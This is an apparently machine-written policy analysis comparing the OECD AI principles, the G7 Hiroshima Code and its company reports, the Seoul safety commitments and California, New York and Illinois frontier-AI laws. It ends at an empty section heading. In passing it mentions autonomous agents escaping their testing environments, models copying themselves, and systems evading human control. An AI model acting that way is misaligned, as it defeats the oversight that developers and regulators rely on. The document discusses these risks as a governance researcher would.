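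Identical definitions can still cover different systems. Suppose a benefits office uses software to apply eligibility rules that officials wrote by hand. The EU AI Act would probably not apply, because its Recital 12 excludes systems that rely solely on rules defined by people to carry out operations automatically. The OECD includes "knowledge-based approaches" among the techniques its definition covers. The recital also mentions them, but only where the system draws inferences from knowledge that people have encoded. If a country copied the definition without the recital, its courts would have to decide for themselves which rule-based systems the definition covers.

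### Which systems a law covers, and when a model may be released

The shared definition establishes what counts as an AI system, but the choices about whether a developer must test a model before launch, and for what, came from elsewhere. An ordinary spam filter is an AI system under the definition because it infers from an email whether to block it. No legislature wants to make the filter's developer publish plans for preventing catastrophes, so laws on frontier models need another criterion. California starts from wording close to the OECD's and then limits its main duties to models above its threshold for training compute. The EU attaches its testing duties to "general-purpose AI models", a term that the OECD Recommendation doesn't define.

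The principles themselves add little guidance on releasing models. The Recommendation states that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable" safety or security risks, and that developers should manage risk at every stage and give meaningful information about a model's capabilities and limitations. It does not tell a developer about to release a model that could help with cyberattacks who decides what is unreasonable, whether an outsider must test the model, or what result should delay the launch. Nor does it require the developer to notify a government or report an incident afterwards. Its description of an AI system's life cycle puts testing before deployment, but adds that the phases are "not necessarily sequential".

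The drafters kept the principles general because they wanted a text that would "stand the test of time", and a 2019 rule about specific tests or amounts of computing power would have been obsolete within a few years. General language also lets a single document apply to both a hospital's diagnostic software and a chatbot, but it is less useful to governments that have to write laws. In the OECD's 2024 survey, the main difficulty adherents reported was turning such high-level principles into practical measures. Some wanted the OECD to assess whether the principles suited frontier models, and one thought more work might be needed to judge how well they dealt with the risks of such models. The revision adopted in May 2024 added the passage on shutting systems down, which applies mainly once a system is running.

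### Advanced and agentic AI since 2025

The Council has not revised the Recommendation since 2024. The OECD has instead published related papers, indicators and guidance, much of it about agents. In 2025 it released a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators for assessing and comparing what AI systems can do. Regulators could use them to describe how capable a model is without relying on training compute, although they do not specify a capability level at which any duty begins.

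A February 2026 OECD working paper, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, compared published definitions of agents with elements of the OECD's definition of an AI system, such as objectives, outputs, autonomy and adaptiveness. All 18 sources it reviewed mentioned objectives and outputs, but only four mentioned data or input, according to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*. The OECD's definition has so far lasted through two changes in the technology. It was amended for generative AI, but its existing terms were general enough to describe agents without another amendment.

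The paper also separates two terms that companies often use interchangeably. The OECD's website summary, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, describes an AI agent as a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them with some autonomy to reach a goal. "Agentic AI" generally means several coordinated agents that divide up a complex task and work on it for long periods with little supervision. PPC Land reports that the full paper describes four levels of autonomy: systems that only make recommendations, those that need a person's approval, those that act unless a person stops them, and those that act with no human involvement. A legislature could attach stricter duties to the higher levels, much as existing laws do with computing power. The OECD has so far presented the work as a foundation for such categories, not as a proposal for rules.

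In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) compared how eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks, including the OECD and G7 principles, define agentic AI, and also looked at six leading developers' systems. They found technical inaccuracies in every definition and a persistent gap between law and technology. Their criticism matters most where a law has to single out agents for special treatment. It is useful, though, for a general definition not to follow current engineering too closely, because wording that matched the agents of 2026 exactly would need replacing when developers changed their designs.

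More recent work has moved from defining agents to studying how organisations use them. The OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations*, published in September 2026, draws on interviews with organisations in several regions and sectors about how they build, use and govern agents. The OECD also collects reports from AI companies for the G7, and in December it published early findings from those reports on the governance of agents. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, another OECD post from December, responds to incidents in which autonomous agents escaped their testing environments.

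The OECD's most demanding text for companies is probably the due diligence guidance it issued on 19 February 2026. Due diligence here means that a company looks for harm it may cause or contribute to, acts to prevent that harm and accounts for what it did. The guidance covers firms that supply inputs for AI, develop models or build AI into their products. According to AlgeriaTech, all OECD members, 17 partner governments and the EU backed the guidance, giving it wider support than the Recommendation. Like the Recommendation, it is non-binding, so a developer that ignores it risks a penalty only where a national law requires the same steps.

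## The G7 Hiroshima Process and its company reports

The OECD principles apply to every AI system and give developers of frontier models little specific guidance. In 2023 the G7 wrote the more specific Hiroshima Code, a voluntary list of 11 actions for organisations that develop the most advanced systems. Since February 2025 companies have been able to publish reports through the OECD on how they carry out these actions. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have done so, but Meta and xAI have not.

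### From the Hiroshima summit to the Code

Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023, and at the Hiroshima summit in May the leaders launched talks on advanced AI. Yoshinaga (2025), in *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, traces the talks through a ministerial meeting in September and the Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto in October. On 30 October the leaders issued 11 guiding principles and the Code. The Code's actions repeat the principles almost word for word and add detail under each. In December ministers adopted principles for everyone who develops, supplies or uses AI, adding a twelfth to the original 11 on responsible use and digital literacy.

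Five months is fast, but the negotiators had earlier work to draw on. *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, a statement by the American developer Inflection AI, describes the Code as building on commitments that companies had made at the White House that July.

The G7 also presented its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* as a stopgap for companies to follow while governments develop "more enduring and/or detailed" approaches. Each country may implement the Code's actions in its own way. If national laws eventually made the Code redundant, its drafters could count that as success.

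### The 11 actions

| Action | What a developer should do | Bearing on release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identify, evaluate and reduce risks, using internal and independent external testing | Before release: tests at several checkpoints |
| 2 | Find and deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after deployment | After release |
| 3 | Publish a system's capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | At release: a transparency report for every significant new release |
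| 4 | Share information on risks and incidents with other companies, governments and researchers | Before and after release |
| 5 | Publish policies for governing AI and managing its risks | Before release: similar to a safety framework |
| 6 | Protect model weights, algorithms, servers and data | Before and after release: prevents theft and unauthorised release |
| 7 | Help users to identify AI-generated content, for example with watermarks | At release, as a feature of the product |
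| 8 | Prioritise research on reducing risks | None directly |
| 9 | Prioritise AI for problems such as climate change and health | None |
| 10 | Help to develop and adopt international technical standards | Indirect, through standards for testing and reporting |
| 11 | Manage data quality and protect personal data and intellectual property | Mostly during training |

Actions 1 and 3 come closest to release rules. Under Action 1, testing should take place in secure environments, "in particular before deployment". The dangers the G7 listed for testing include help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Under Action 3, the transparency report should cover the evaluations and the results of red-teaming (adversarial testing).

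The Code leaves the decision to launch with the company. If tests show that a new model gives useful help with a dangerous pathogen, the developer should reduce the risk, document what it did and describe the evaluation in its report. The Code includes a general sentence against deploying systems that pose "substantial risks" to safety, but the G7 did not specify which test results would indicate a substantial risk or give any outsider the power to decide. It also set no compute threshold, no definition of a "significant" release and no deadline for reporting an incident. Action 6 covers the theft or leak of model weights, but the Code does not specifically address developers that choose to publish them.

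### Who wrote the questions and who checks the answers

The G7 promised in the Code to develop ways of monitoring what companies did. Italy took over the presidency in 2024, and a G7 working group asked the OECD to design the monitoring. The G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024) describes a draft questionnaire that the working group oversaw and the OECD supported, with input from businesses, academics, civil society and research institutes. Between July and September 2024, the OECD tested the questionnaire with 20 organisations from 10 countries, which did not include France or Italy.

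AI developers helped design the questions they would be asked. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists 17 organisations on the task force that advised on the questions. Fourteen were companies or parts of companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The other three were a German research centre, a French testing laboratory and SaferAI, a non-profit group.

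The first questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions in seven sections, each linked to particular actions in the Code. Most questions took free-text answers. Companies described how they classify risks, test models, protect weights, handle incidents and label AI-generated content. No question covered which test results would stop a launch or whether any had ever done so.

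A company submits its answers online and confirms that they are accurate to the best of its knowledge. Nobody else checks them. In the register of reports, the OECD warns that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" what companies send. Participants receive a brand to show that they took part, but the OECD says the brand does not endorse their practices or certify that they comply with the Code.

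### The first round of reports

The register lists 25 reports from the first round, published between February and December 2025. Nine came from Japanese companies. Only organisations from OECD or GPAI members, or from countries that adhere to the OECD Recommendation, could report, so Chinese developers could not take part. Meta, Mistral AI and xAI were eligible but did not submit reports. Meta and Mistral had both sat on the task force, and fewer than half of its 17 organisations submitted a report, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology.

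*How are AI developers managing risks?*, the OECD's own analysis by Perset and Fialho Esposito from September 2025, compared the practices described in the first 20 reports. According to the OECD's summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, organisations building highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, and larger technology firms evaluated risk in more advanced ways. Companies that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but watermarks and similar tools were still largely limited to trials at the larger firms. Several participants said that writing the report had helped their technical, legal and executive teams coordinate.

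The analysis is a useful catalogue of what these organisations say they do, but it can't show how often or how well they do it because it relies on their own descriptions. Reports from twenty volunteers cannot support the summary's conclusion that transparency is becoming "a norm, not an exception", especially when some of the best-known developers did not take part.

Bogen and colleagues studied 24 reports, conducted interviews and ran a survey. The 110 survey responses came through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so they probably overrepresent people who already follow AI policy. Even so, about half of the respondents knew of the framework but not in detail.

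Their reading of the reports is the stronger evidence. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on a single model. Most did not clearly separate current practices from planned or experimental ones. They described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results. Although they have the staff to answer fully, some frontier developers gave less detail than smaller firms and relied on documents they had published elsewhere.

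### Two answers to one question

OpenAI and Anthropic both published their first reports on 15 April 2025. The closest the questionnaire came to covering release decisions was a question about how each organisation tests whether a model is fit to move "beyond the development stage".

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes the company's use of both human and automated red-teaming. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers who spoke 45 languages between them, and some had access to versions of the model for several months. It also worked with the American and British AI safety institutes and with two independent evaluators, METR and Apollo Research. This part of the report does not explain how bad a result would have to be to delay a launch.

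Part of that explanation is in an answer to another question. OpenAI rates its models for dangerous capabilities, and a model rated "High" needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks before the company deploys it. A model rated "Critical" needs such safeguards before development continues. OpenAI assigns the ratings and judges the safeguards itself.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the testing question in one sentence, referring readers to a section of the company's Transparency Hub. Most of its other answers do the same. The linked pages may contain as much detail as OpenAI's answer, and a company that already publishes this information has some reason not to repeat it. The report does state that Anthropic publishes a model or system card, or an addendum to one, with each release, as Action 3 calls for.

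The difference matters most to someone comparing the companies later. OpenAI's answer records what it claimed in April 2025, but the page Anthropic linked to may have changed since, and a reader could then see the original only if somebody had kept a copy. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies answer inside the report, even if they have to paste in existing text.

### Version 2.0 and its wider membership

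The OECD launched a new version of the framework in Paris on 28 May 2026, during France's G7 presidency, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. Model developers, companies that build applications and organisations that use AI now see different questions, so a small firm that doesn't hold model weights no longer has to explain how it would secure them. The form also requires less free text and covers AI agents. More than 50 organisations had pledged to report, according to the OECD (2026), which asked for submissions by 1 September for its next analysis.

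Thirty-one reports appeared on 2 October and four more in November. The total of 35 was ten more than in the whole first round, and at least 15 of the original 25 organisations returned, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Pledges did not reliably predict who would report. Of the roughly 55 organisations on the OECD's list of pledges, about 20 had a new report in the register by the end of November. Amazon and Mistral AI had pledged but were not among them, while Anthropic reported without being on the list.

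Ten of the 35 new reports came from France, which had none in the first round. Japanese companies made up the largest group in that round. Both times, the most reports came from the country that had done the most to promote the framework at the time. Encouragement from a company's own government therefore seems to matter, which is worrying because the G7 presidency changes every year.

Many of the newcomers do not work on frontier AI. They include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and Malt, a marketplace for freelancers. A Korean preparatory school has reported in both rounds. The G7 wrote the Code for organisations developing the most advanced systems, but the OECD said in its press release that the changes extend the framework's reach "beyond large model developers".

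This need not weaken the reports from frontier developers. Separate questions for each role could make those reports easier to compare. A hospital or bank choosing an AI supplier may also learn more from a firm that sells applications than from the company that trained the underlying model. But the OECD and the G7 may come to measure success by the number of reports. If 30 more small firms joined and Anthropic and OpenAI left, the total would rise, but the public would learn much less about how companies test frontier models before release.

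### Supporters abroad and changes of government

Japan launched the Hiroshima Process Friends Group in May 2024 for governments inside and outside the G7. The group had 66 member countries and regions by March 2026, up from 58 the previous October. The March figures come from *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page kept by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a civil society group. Companies, international organisations and non-profits can join a separate Partners' Community, which had 38 members.

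A government's membership of the Friends Group does not by itself allow its companies to report. In January 2026, companies from 13 member countries, including Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates, could not submit a report because their governments met none of the OECD's conditions. Bogen and colleagues urged the OECD to let them take part.

The process has at least survived a change of government in the United States. The OECD opened the reporting framework on 7 February 2025, less than three weeks after President Trump took office. In June, the G7 leaders, including Trump, named the Hiroshima Process as a way to build trust in AI, though they did so in a plan to get more businesses to use AI. In December, G7 ministers asked the OECD to make the reports easier to understand. Neither the leaders' plan nor the ministers' request added to what a developer should do before a release.

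### How Japan brought the Code home

The clearest borrowing is in Japan's *AI Guidelines for Business*, which two ministries first published in April 2024. The 2026 edition reprints the Hiroshima principles and, in the chapter for developers, the text of the Code. The copying is so literal that the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' English translation includes page numbers from the G7's document in the middle of sentences. Developers of advanced systems are "encouraged to refer to" the Code.

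These guidelines are not binding. The preface to *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), issued by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, gives the government's reasons for preferring soft law. The government sees AI as a remedy for a shrinking workforce, thinks legislation moves too slowly for the technology, and fears that detailed rules would discourage innovation.

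Japan then passed a statute, usually called the AI Promotion Act, which came fully into force in September 2025. Article 13 provides for guidelines aligned with international standards (Ohebashi, 2025). The Act has no penalties, but according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, the government can advise a business that fails to meet its obligations, and can publish the business's name if the government considers this necessary.

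The guidelines under Article 13 followed on 19 December 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025) tells businesses to use international norms, and a footnote gives the Hiroshima Code as an example. Another footnote suggests the OECD reporting framework as a tool for managing risk. A third, closely following the wording of Action 1, calls it "desirable" to combine "diverse internal testing methods and independent external testing methods", such as red-teaming.

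Documents link the G7's text to guidelines issued under a Japanese statute, but a developer releasing a frontier model in Japan faces no penalty under the Act for skipping the tests or declining to report. Japan led the negotiations, so its use of the Code is weak evidence that the Hiroshima Process can change the policy of a government that wanted something else. The policy carried over from Prime Minister Kishida, who launched the process, to Ishiba and then Takaichi, though all three led the same party.

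Yoshinaga argues that soft law works in Japan because companies expect that ignoring it could damage their reputation, lose them government support, or lead to stricter rules. Leading firms also sit on the commissions that write the guidelines, which makes the results harder for them to reject. The nine Japanese reports in the first round fit this account. But Yoshinaga gives no figures on compliance, and reporting on one's practices is easier than delaying a product. She accepts that the government may need stronger measures if voluntary compliance fails.

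### Resemblances in other countries' rules

Other release rules resemble parts of the Code, but no comparable evidence links them to it. California's transparency reports resemble Action 3, its published safety frameworks resemble Action 5, and its incident reports go further than Action 4 by setting deadlines. The Code predates California's law, SB 53, and could have influenced it, but SB 53 doesn't name the Code. The Code also drew on promises that American companies had made at the White House, and California's legislators could have taken the same ideas directly from those companies. Under the EU AI Act, the EU Code of Practice must take account of international approaches, so its drafters could have used the Hiroshima Code, but the requirement doesn't show that they did.

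Binding law has some influence on the voluntary reports. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, noticed how much companies in the OECD's analysis emphasised EU legislation as a source of their approach to governing AI. A company could reuse its work on avoiding EU fines when writing its Hiroshima report. So even if a report describes a careful testing programme, the Code may have had little to do with the company's decision to set it up.

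### The case for and against voluntary reports

The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a member of the Partners' Community, welcomed the first reports as a step towards accountability. But in June 2025 it told the G7 that voluntary commitments would not protect human rights, and asked for laws to make the Hiroshima principles enforceable. It also wanted an obligation to shut down AI systems that evade human control, which is much stricter than anything in the Code.

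Defenders answer that companies will disclose more if they don't expect to be punished for it. In the OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, several participants say that even a modest report deserves celebration. Participants also strongly oppose ranking the reports, arguing that it would penalise honesty and deter companies. Their concern is reasonable, since a firm that admits a weakness could rank below one that doesn't disclose its own.

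One stated aim of the framework is to make companies' measures comparable, and Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) repeats this aim on behalf of business federations. If nobody compares the reports, a careful developer gains little over a careless one that writes well. Bogen and colleagues suspect that some companies resist comparison because it would expose gaps in their practices. Their institution has received donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one author had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time the study appeared, but they criticize large developers fairly directly.

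Their proposals would keep reporting voluntary but make it harder to submit a poor report. The OECD would set minimum contents for the reports and ask for some numbers, and companies would state which parts an outsider had audited, when, and with what result. Governments could also consider the reports when they buy AI systems. That would give Meta or xAI a commercial reason to take part, but until audits became common, officials would be choosing suppliers partly based on unaudited answers.

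## The Seoul company commitments and the laws that followed

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework, set its own risk limits, and hold back any model whose risks it could not keep within those limits. The G7's Hiroshima Code, issued seven months earlier, had not specified which test results should stop a launch. Since the summit, California, New York and Illinois have made safety frameworks compulsory, but none of them requires a company to hold back a model.

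### What the companies promised

The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May, the first day of the summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the initial signatories, including most of the leading American developers, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, Zhipu AI of China, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies (01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia) had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

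AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the commitments' eight numbered paragraphs. Companies agree to assess severe risks before they deploy a frontier model and, where appropriate, before and during training. They agree to set thresholds at which a risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced, explain how they chose them, and give specific examples. They also describe in advance what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and agree "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't bring the risk below it. Companies were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

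Suppose a company decides that its model must never give a novice enough help to make a nerve agent. If tests show that a new model can give that much help, the company may add filters and test again. If people can still get around the filters, the company has promised not to release the model.

The company makes every judgement in that example. It chooses the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the filters work. It should take advice on thresholds from "trusted actors", including its home government, but only "as appropriate". Companies may change their approach as the science develops, as long as they explain the change publicly.

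### Who published a framework

Twelve of the 20 companies published the frameworks they had promised. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the independent evaluator METR, names six that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. These six include all three Chinese signatories and Mistral, whose home country hosted the Paris summit. IBM summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight failures, presumably including IBM and Samsung.

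The deadline the companies had agreed on seems to have made a difference. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote frameworks in 2023, before the Seoul commitments. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) counted only four companies with a published framework by September 2024. By March 2025, METR listed twelve. Some of the eight newcomers might have published anyway, but so many in half a year, around the deadline, would be an odd coincidence. The effect then stopped, and in September 2026 Zhu could still find only twelve developers with a published framework (*Silent Revision*, 2026).

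*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the commitments in each of the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers gave the first scores and two others reviewed them. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%.

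Those percentages look worse than they are, because AI risk management is newer than reactor safety. A fairer comparison is with what the companies have shown to be possible. A framework that combined the best provision from any company on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

The companies scored lowest on what matters most to the Seoul promise. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Most used phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development. If a company never says where its threshold is, outsiders can't check whether it has kept its promise to stop there.

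Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote, which may differ from what the companies do. For example, they note that xAI's framework committed it to share evaluation results, but xAI released Grok 4 without a model card. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which helped G42 write the framework they ranked third.

Companies were similarly divided in how well they kept an earlier set of promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on their pledges to the Biden administration. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, and the other ten averaged 41%. On Stelling and colleagues' scale, the same six average 24% and the other six companies 14%. The association publishes guidance on writing frameworks, which may help its members. They are also among the richest developers, with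 the most staff to write such documents.

### How the frameworks changed

Companies have since revised their frameworks. Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive versions from seven companies and traced each commitment from the old text to the new one. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed in substance, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Google DeepMind, for example, had set one threshold at AI that doubled the 2020–2024 rate of AI research progress. The new version replaced this with "substantially accelerating" progress compared with historical rates, although the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

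Many of these changes are hard to notice. Zhu also read any changelog or announcement that came with each revision. Companies left 30% of the material changes out of these accounts entirely, and for another 34% they mentioned the general subject but not what had changed or in which direction. They left weakened commitments unclear or unmentioned more often (70%) than strengthened ones (52%). The exact figures are uncertain because AI models did much of the coding of the changes and no second person coded them independently, though two other models that recoded a sample got similar results.

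The Seoul signatories had promised to explain changes in approach, "including their reasons". According to Zhu, xAI revised its framework four times without publishing any explanation. This is difficult to reconcile with that promise.

Anthropic did give reasons for a much bigger change. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) presented the new policy as keeping what had worked and making the company's decisions more transparent. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company blamed the change on "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

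Whether this broke the Seoul commitments depends on how one reads the clause that lets "approaches" evolve. Anthropic could say that it changed its approach and explained why. But the promise not to deploy applies when every approach to reducing the risk has failed, and a signatory that can revise that promise too has committed itself to very little. Anthropic's complaint about competition is still serious. A company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals and may not make anyone safer, which is a reason to put the duty not to deploy in law.

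### The state laws beside the Seoul text

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025 and Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Signatories, for models that "match or exceed" the most advanced | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Both use the same compute figure |
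| Safety framework | Publish one "focused on severe risks" | Publish it, follow it and review it every year | Both require one; Illinois adds a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| Thresholds | Set the point at which risks become "intolerable" | Describe thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Both follow California's template |
| At release | Assess risks "before deploying"; report capabilities and limitations publicly | Publish a transparency report; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments | Both follow California's template |
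| Incidents | No duty to report | 15 days, or 24 hours if a life is in imminent danger | 72 hours in New York, and in the Illinois bill before signature |
| Holding a model back | Do not develop or deploy if risks stay above the thresholds | No such duty | No such duty |
| Penalties | None | Up to $1 million per violation | New York: up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

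Governor Kathy Hochul stated the New York act's deadline and penalties when she signed it. In California, the penalties apply to large developers, and only the attorney general can sue. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the revenue threshold, so a single fine would matter mainly for the publicity.

SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it takes account of international standards, but not to follow them. However, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the attorney general can seek a penalty if a company writes in its framework that it tests models by a particular standard and then doesn't. A voluntary standard thus becomes enforceable against a company that adopts it, until the company rewrites its framework.

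International standards also inform updates to the law. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definition of a frontier model, it must consider the thresholds in those standards. This could become the more important link, because the definition affects which companies the law covers.

### Where California's duties came from

In SB 53, legislators found that major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough. Neither the statute nor the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the summary prepared for senators before their final vote, mentions Seoul. The summary quotes the bill's sponsors, who described the framework duty as "in line with voluntary commitments that companies have already made". Those commitments could mean the ones made in Seoul, the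 White House pledges or both.

There is much more direct evidence for a source within the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then asked a group of experts for advice. Their California Report on Frontier AI Policy came out in June 2025. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, published the following month, Senator Scott Wiener announced amendments based on the report's recommendations. The sponsors matched the bill to the report point by point, covering published frameworks, pre-deployment test results, incident reports and whistleblower protection. They traced other details to Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much developers disclose.

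The dates are also evidence against Seoul as the origin. Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers to adopt safety protocols, in February 2024, three months before the summit. The shared wording doesn't settle whether SB 53 drew on the Seoul text. Both refer to securing "unreleased model weights", a phrase distinctive enough to suggest borrowing, but the companies had already used it in their 2023 White House pledges, and the British government said that the Seoul commitments built on those pledges.

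At least one of the three leaders of California's expert group knew about the Seoul commitments. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had praised them in the British government's announcement, though that doesn't show that he took any recommendation from them.

Company practice therefore probably led to both the commitments and the state law. GovAI also describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The Seoul commitments contributed by spreading the practice to more companies. If only four frameworks had existed, California's legislators would have found it harder to call them an industry best practice or to dismiss objections that the duty was impractical. By 2025 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI had also published frameworks, and the sponsors could argue that SB 53 required little of large companies beyond what they already did.

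*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to carry out California's SB 53, says that the law inspired those in New York and Illinois. Any influence the Seoul commitments had on those two states' laws probably came through California's.

### The promise that stayed voluntary

California nearly gave legal force to the promise to withhold a model. SB 1047 would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a state board to oversee compliance. Both houses passed it, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. He accepted that the problem was urgent but said that any rules must rest on empirical evidence and be able to change with the technology. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025, but the state dropped it when rewriting the act to resemble the law California had since enacted.

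Under SB 53, a large developer may deploy a model whatever its risk review finds, unless its own framework forbids it. A company that wrote the Seoul promise into its framework would be legally bound by it, at least until it published a new version. The law gives companies a reason to leave firm promises out of their frameworks, because a company can be penalized for breaking any it includes.

Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and part of it follows the statute almost word for word. Anthropic could therefore meet its legal duties through this framework and leave its broader promises, including the pause commitment it later dropped, in another document.

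SB 53 also does not require two smaller parts of the Seoul commitments. Companies had agreed to seek their home governments' advice on thresholds, where appropriate, and to give specific examples of intolerable risks.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of California's law to technology industry lobbying. There is also a case for starting with disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A ban on unreasonable risk would also require someone to decide what is unreasonable, and the tests they would rely on are still immature.

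Legislators usually find a voluntary promise easy to enact because companies have already accepted it. The Seoul signatories had accepted such a promise, but it restricted them less than a statutory ban would because they decided when it applied. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) illustrates the difference. The company, a Seoul signatory, now supports compulsory federal evaluation of the most capable models before release, but it wants the evaluators to recommend safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments".

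### The first year of SB 53

Outsiders can't yet tell how many incidents developers have reported to California. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will not start publishing anonymised summaries until 2027. Most of the available evidence concerns the published frameworks.

So far, the duty to justify material changes to a framework has not made revisions easier to follow. By Zhu's stricter measure, companies failed to clearly identify 60% of the material changes in revisions completed before 2026 and 67% in later ones. The comparison rests on only eight revisions, too few to show that the law made revisions harder to follow. The share of changes that weakened a commitment fell slightly, from 78% to 72%, so there is also no sign that companies rushed to weaken their frameworks once the frameworks became enforceable.

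Zhu blames the design of the duty, which lets a company justify a revision in general terms, for instance by saying that it has made its safeguards more flexible, without listing the promises it has loosened. Zhu proposes that developers list each material change and say whether it tightens or loosens a promise. A marked-up copy of the old text would be enough. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for the February 2026 revision that removed the pause. Anthropic's compliance framework has a detailed changelog, but the company withdrew the three earlier versions, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

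xAI's latest revision raises a question for the attorney general. Zhu found 44 material changes between the versions of December 2025 and June 2026, and no published account of them. SB 53 doesn't define a "material modification", but 44 changes of substance would be a strange thing to leave outside the term.

The incident rules have a different weakness. For example, a developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, cite work by Gomez and colleagues that found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that are individually too small to count. Yet a state trying to gather evidence before a disaster would most want to know about near misses.

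Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step. They want California to build up independent evaluation and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Several of the writers have since changed jobs, including one who now works at the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and Cuéllar, who is now at Anthropic.

California has begun to go further. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes one new law that creates a voluntary scheme for state-approved auditors and another that will require AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither requires developers to hire an auditor. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend policies on compulsory independent checks, auditors placed inside companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. On 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s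 nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps towards "mandatory safety standards and oversight". Moses points out that no California law yet sets a safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release, and that any such law would face federal opposition.

### South Korea and Australia

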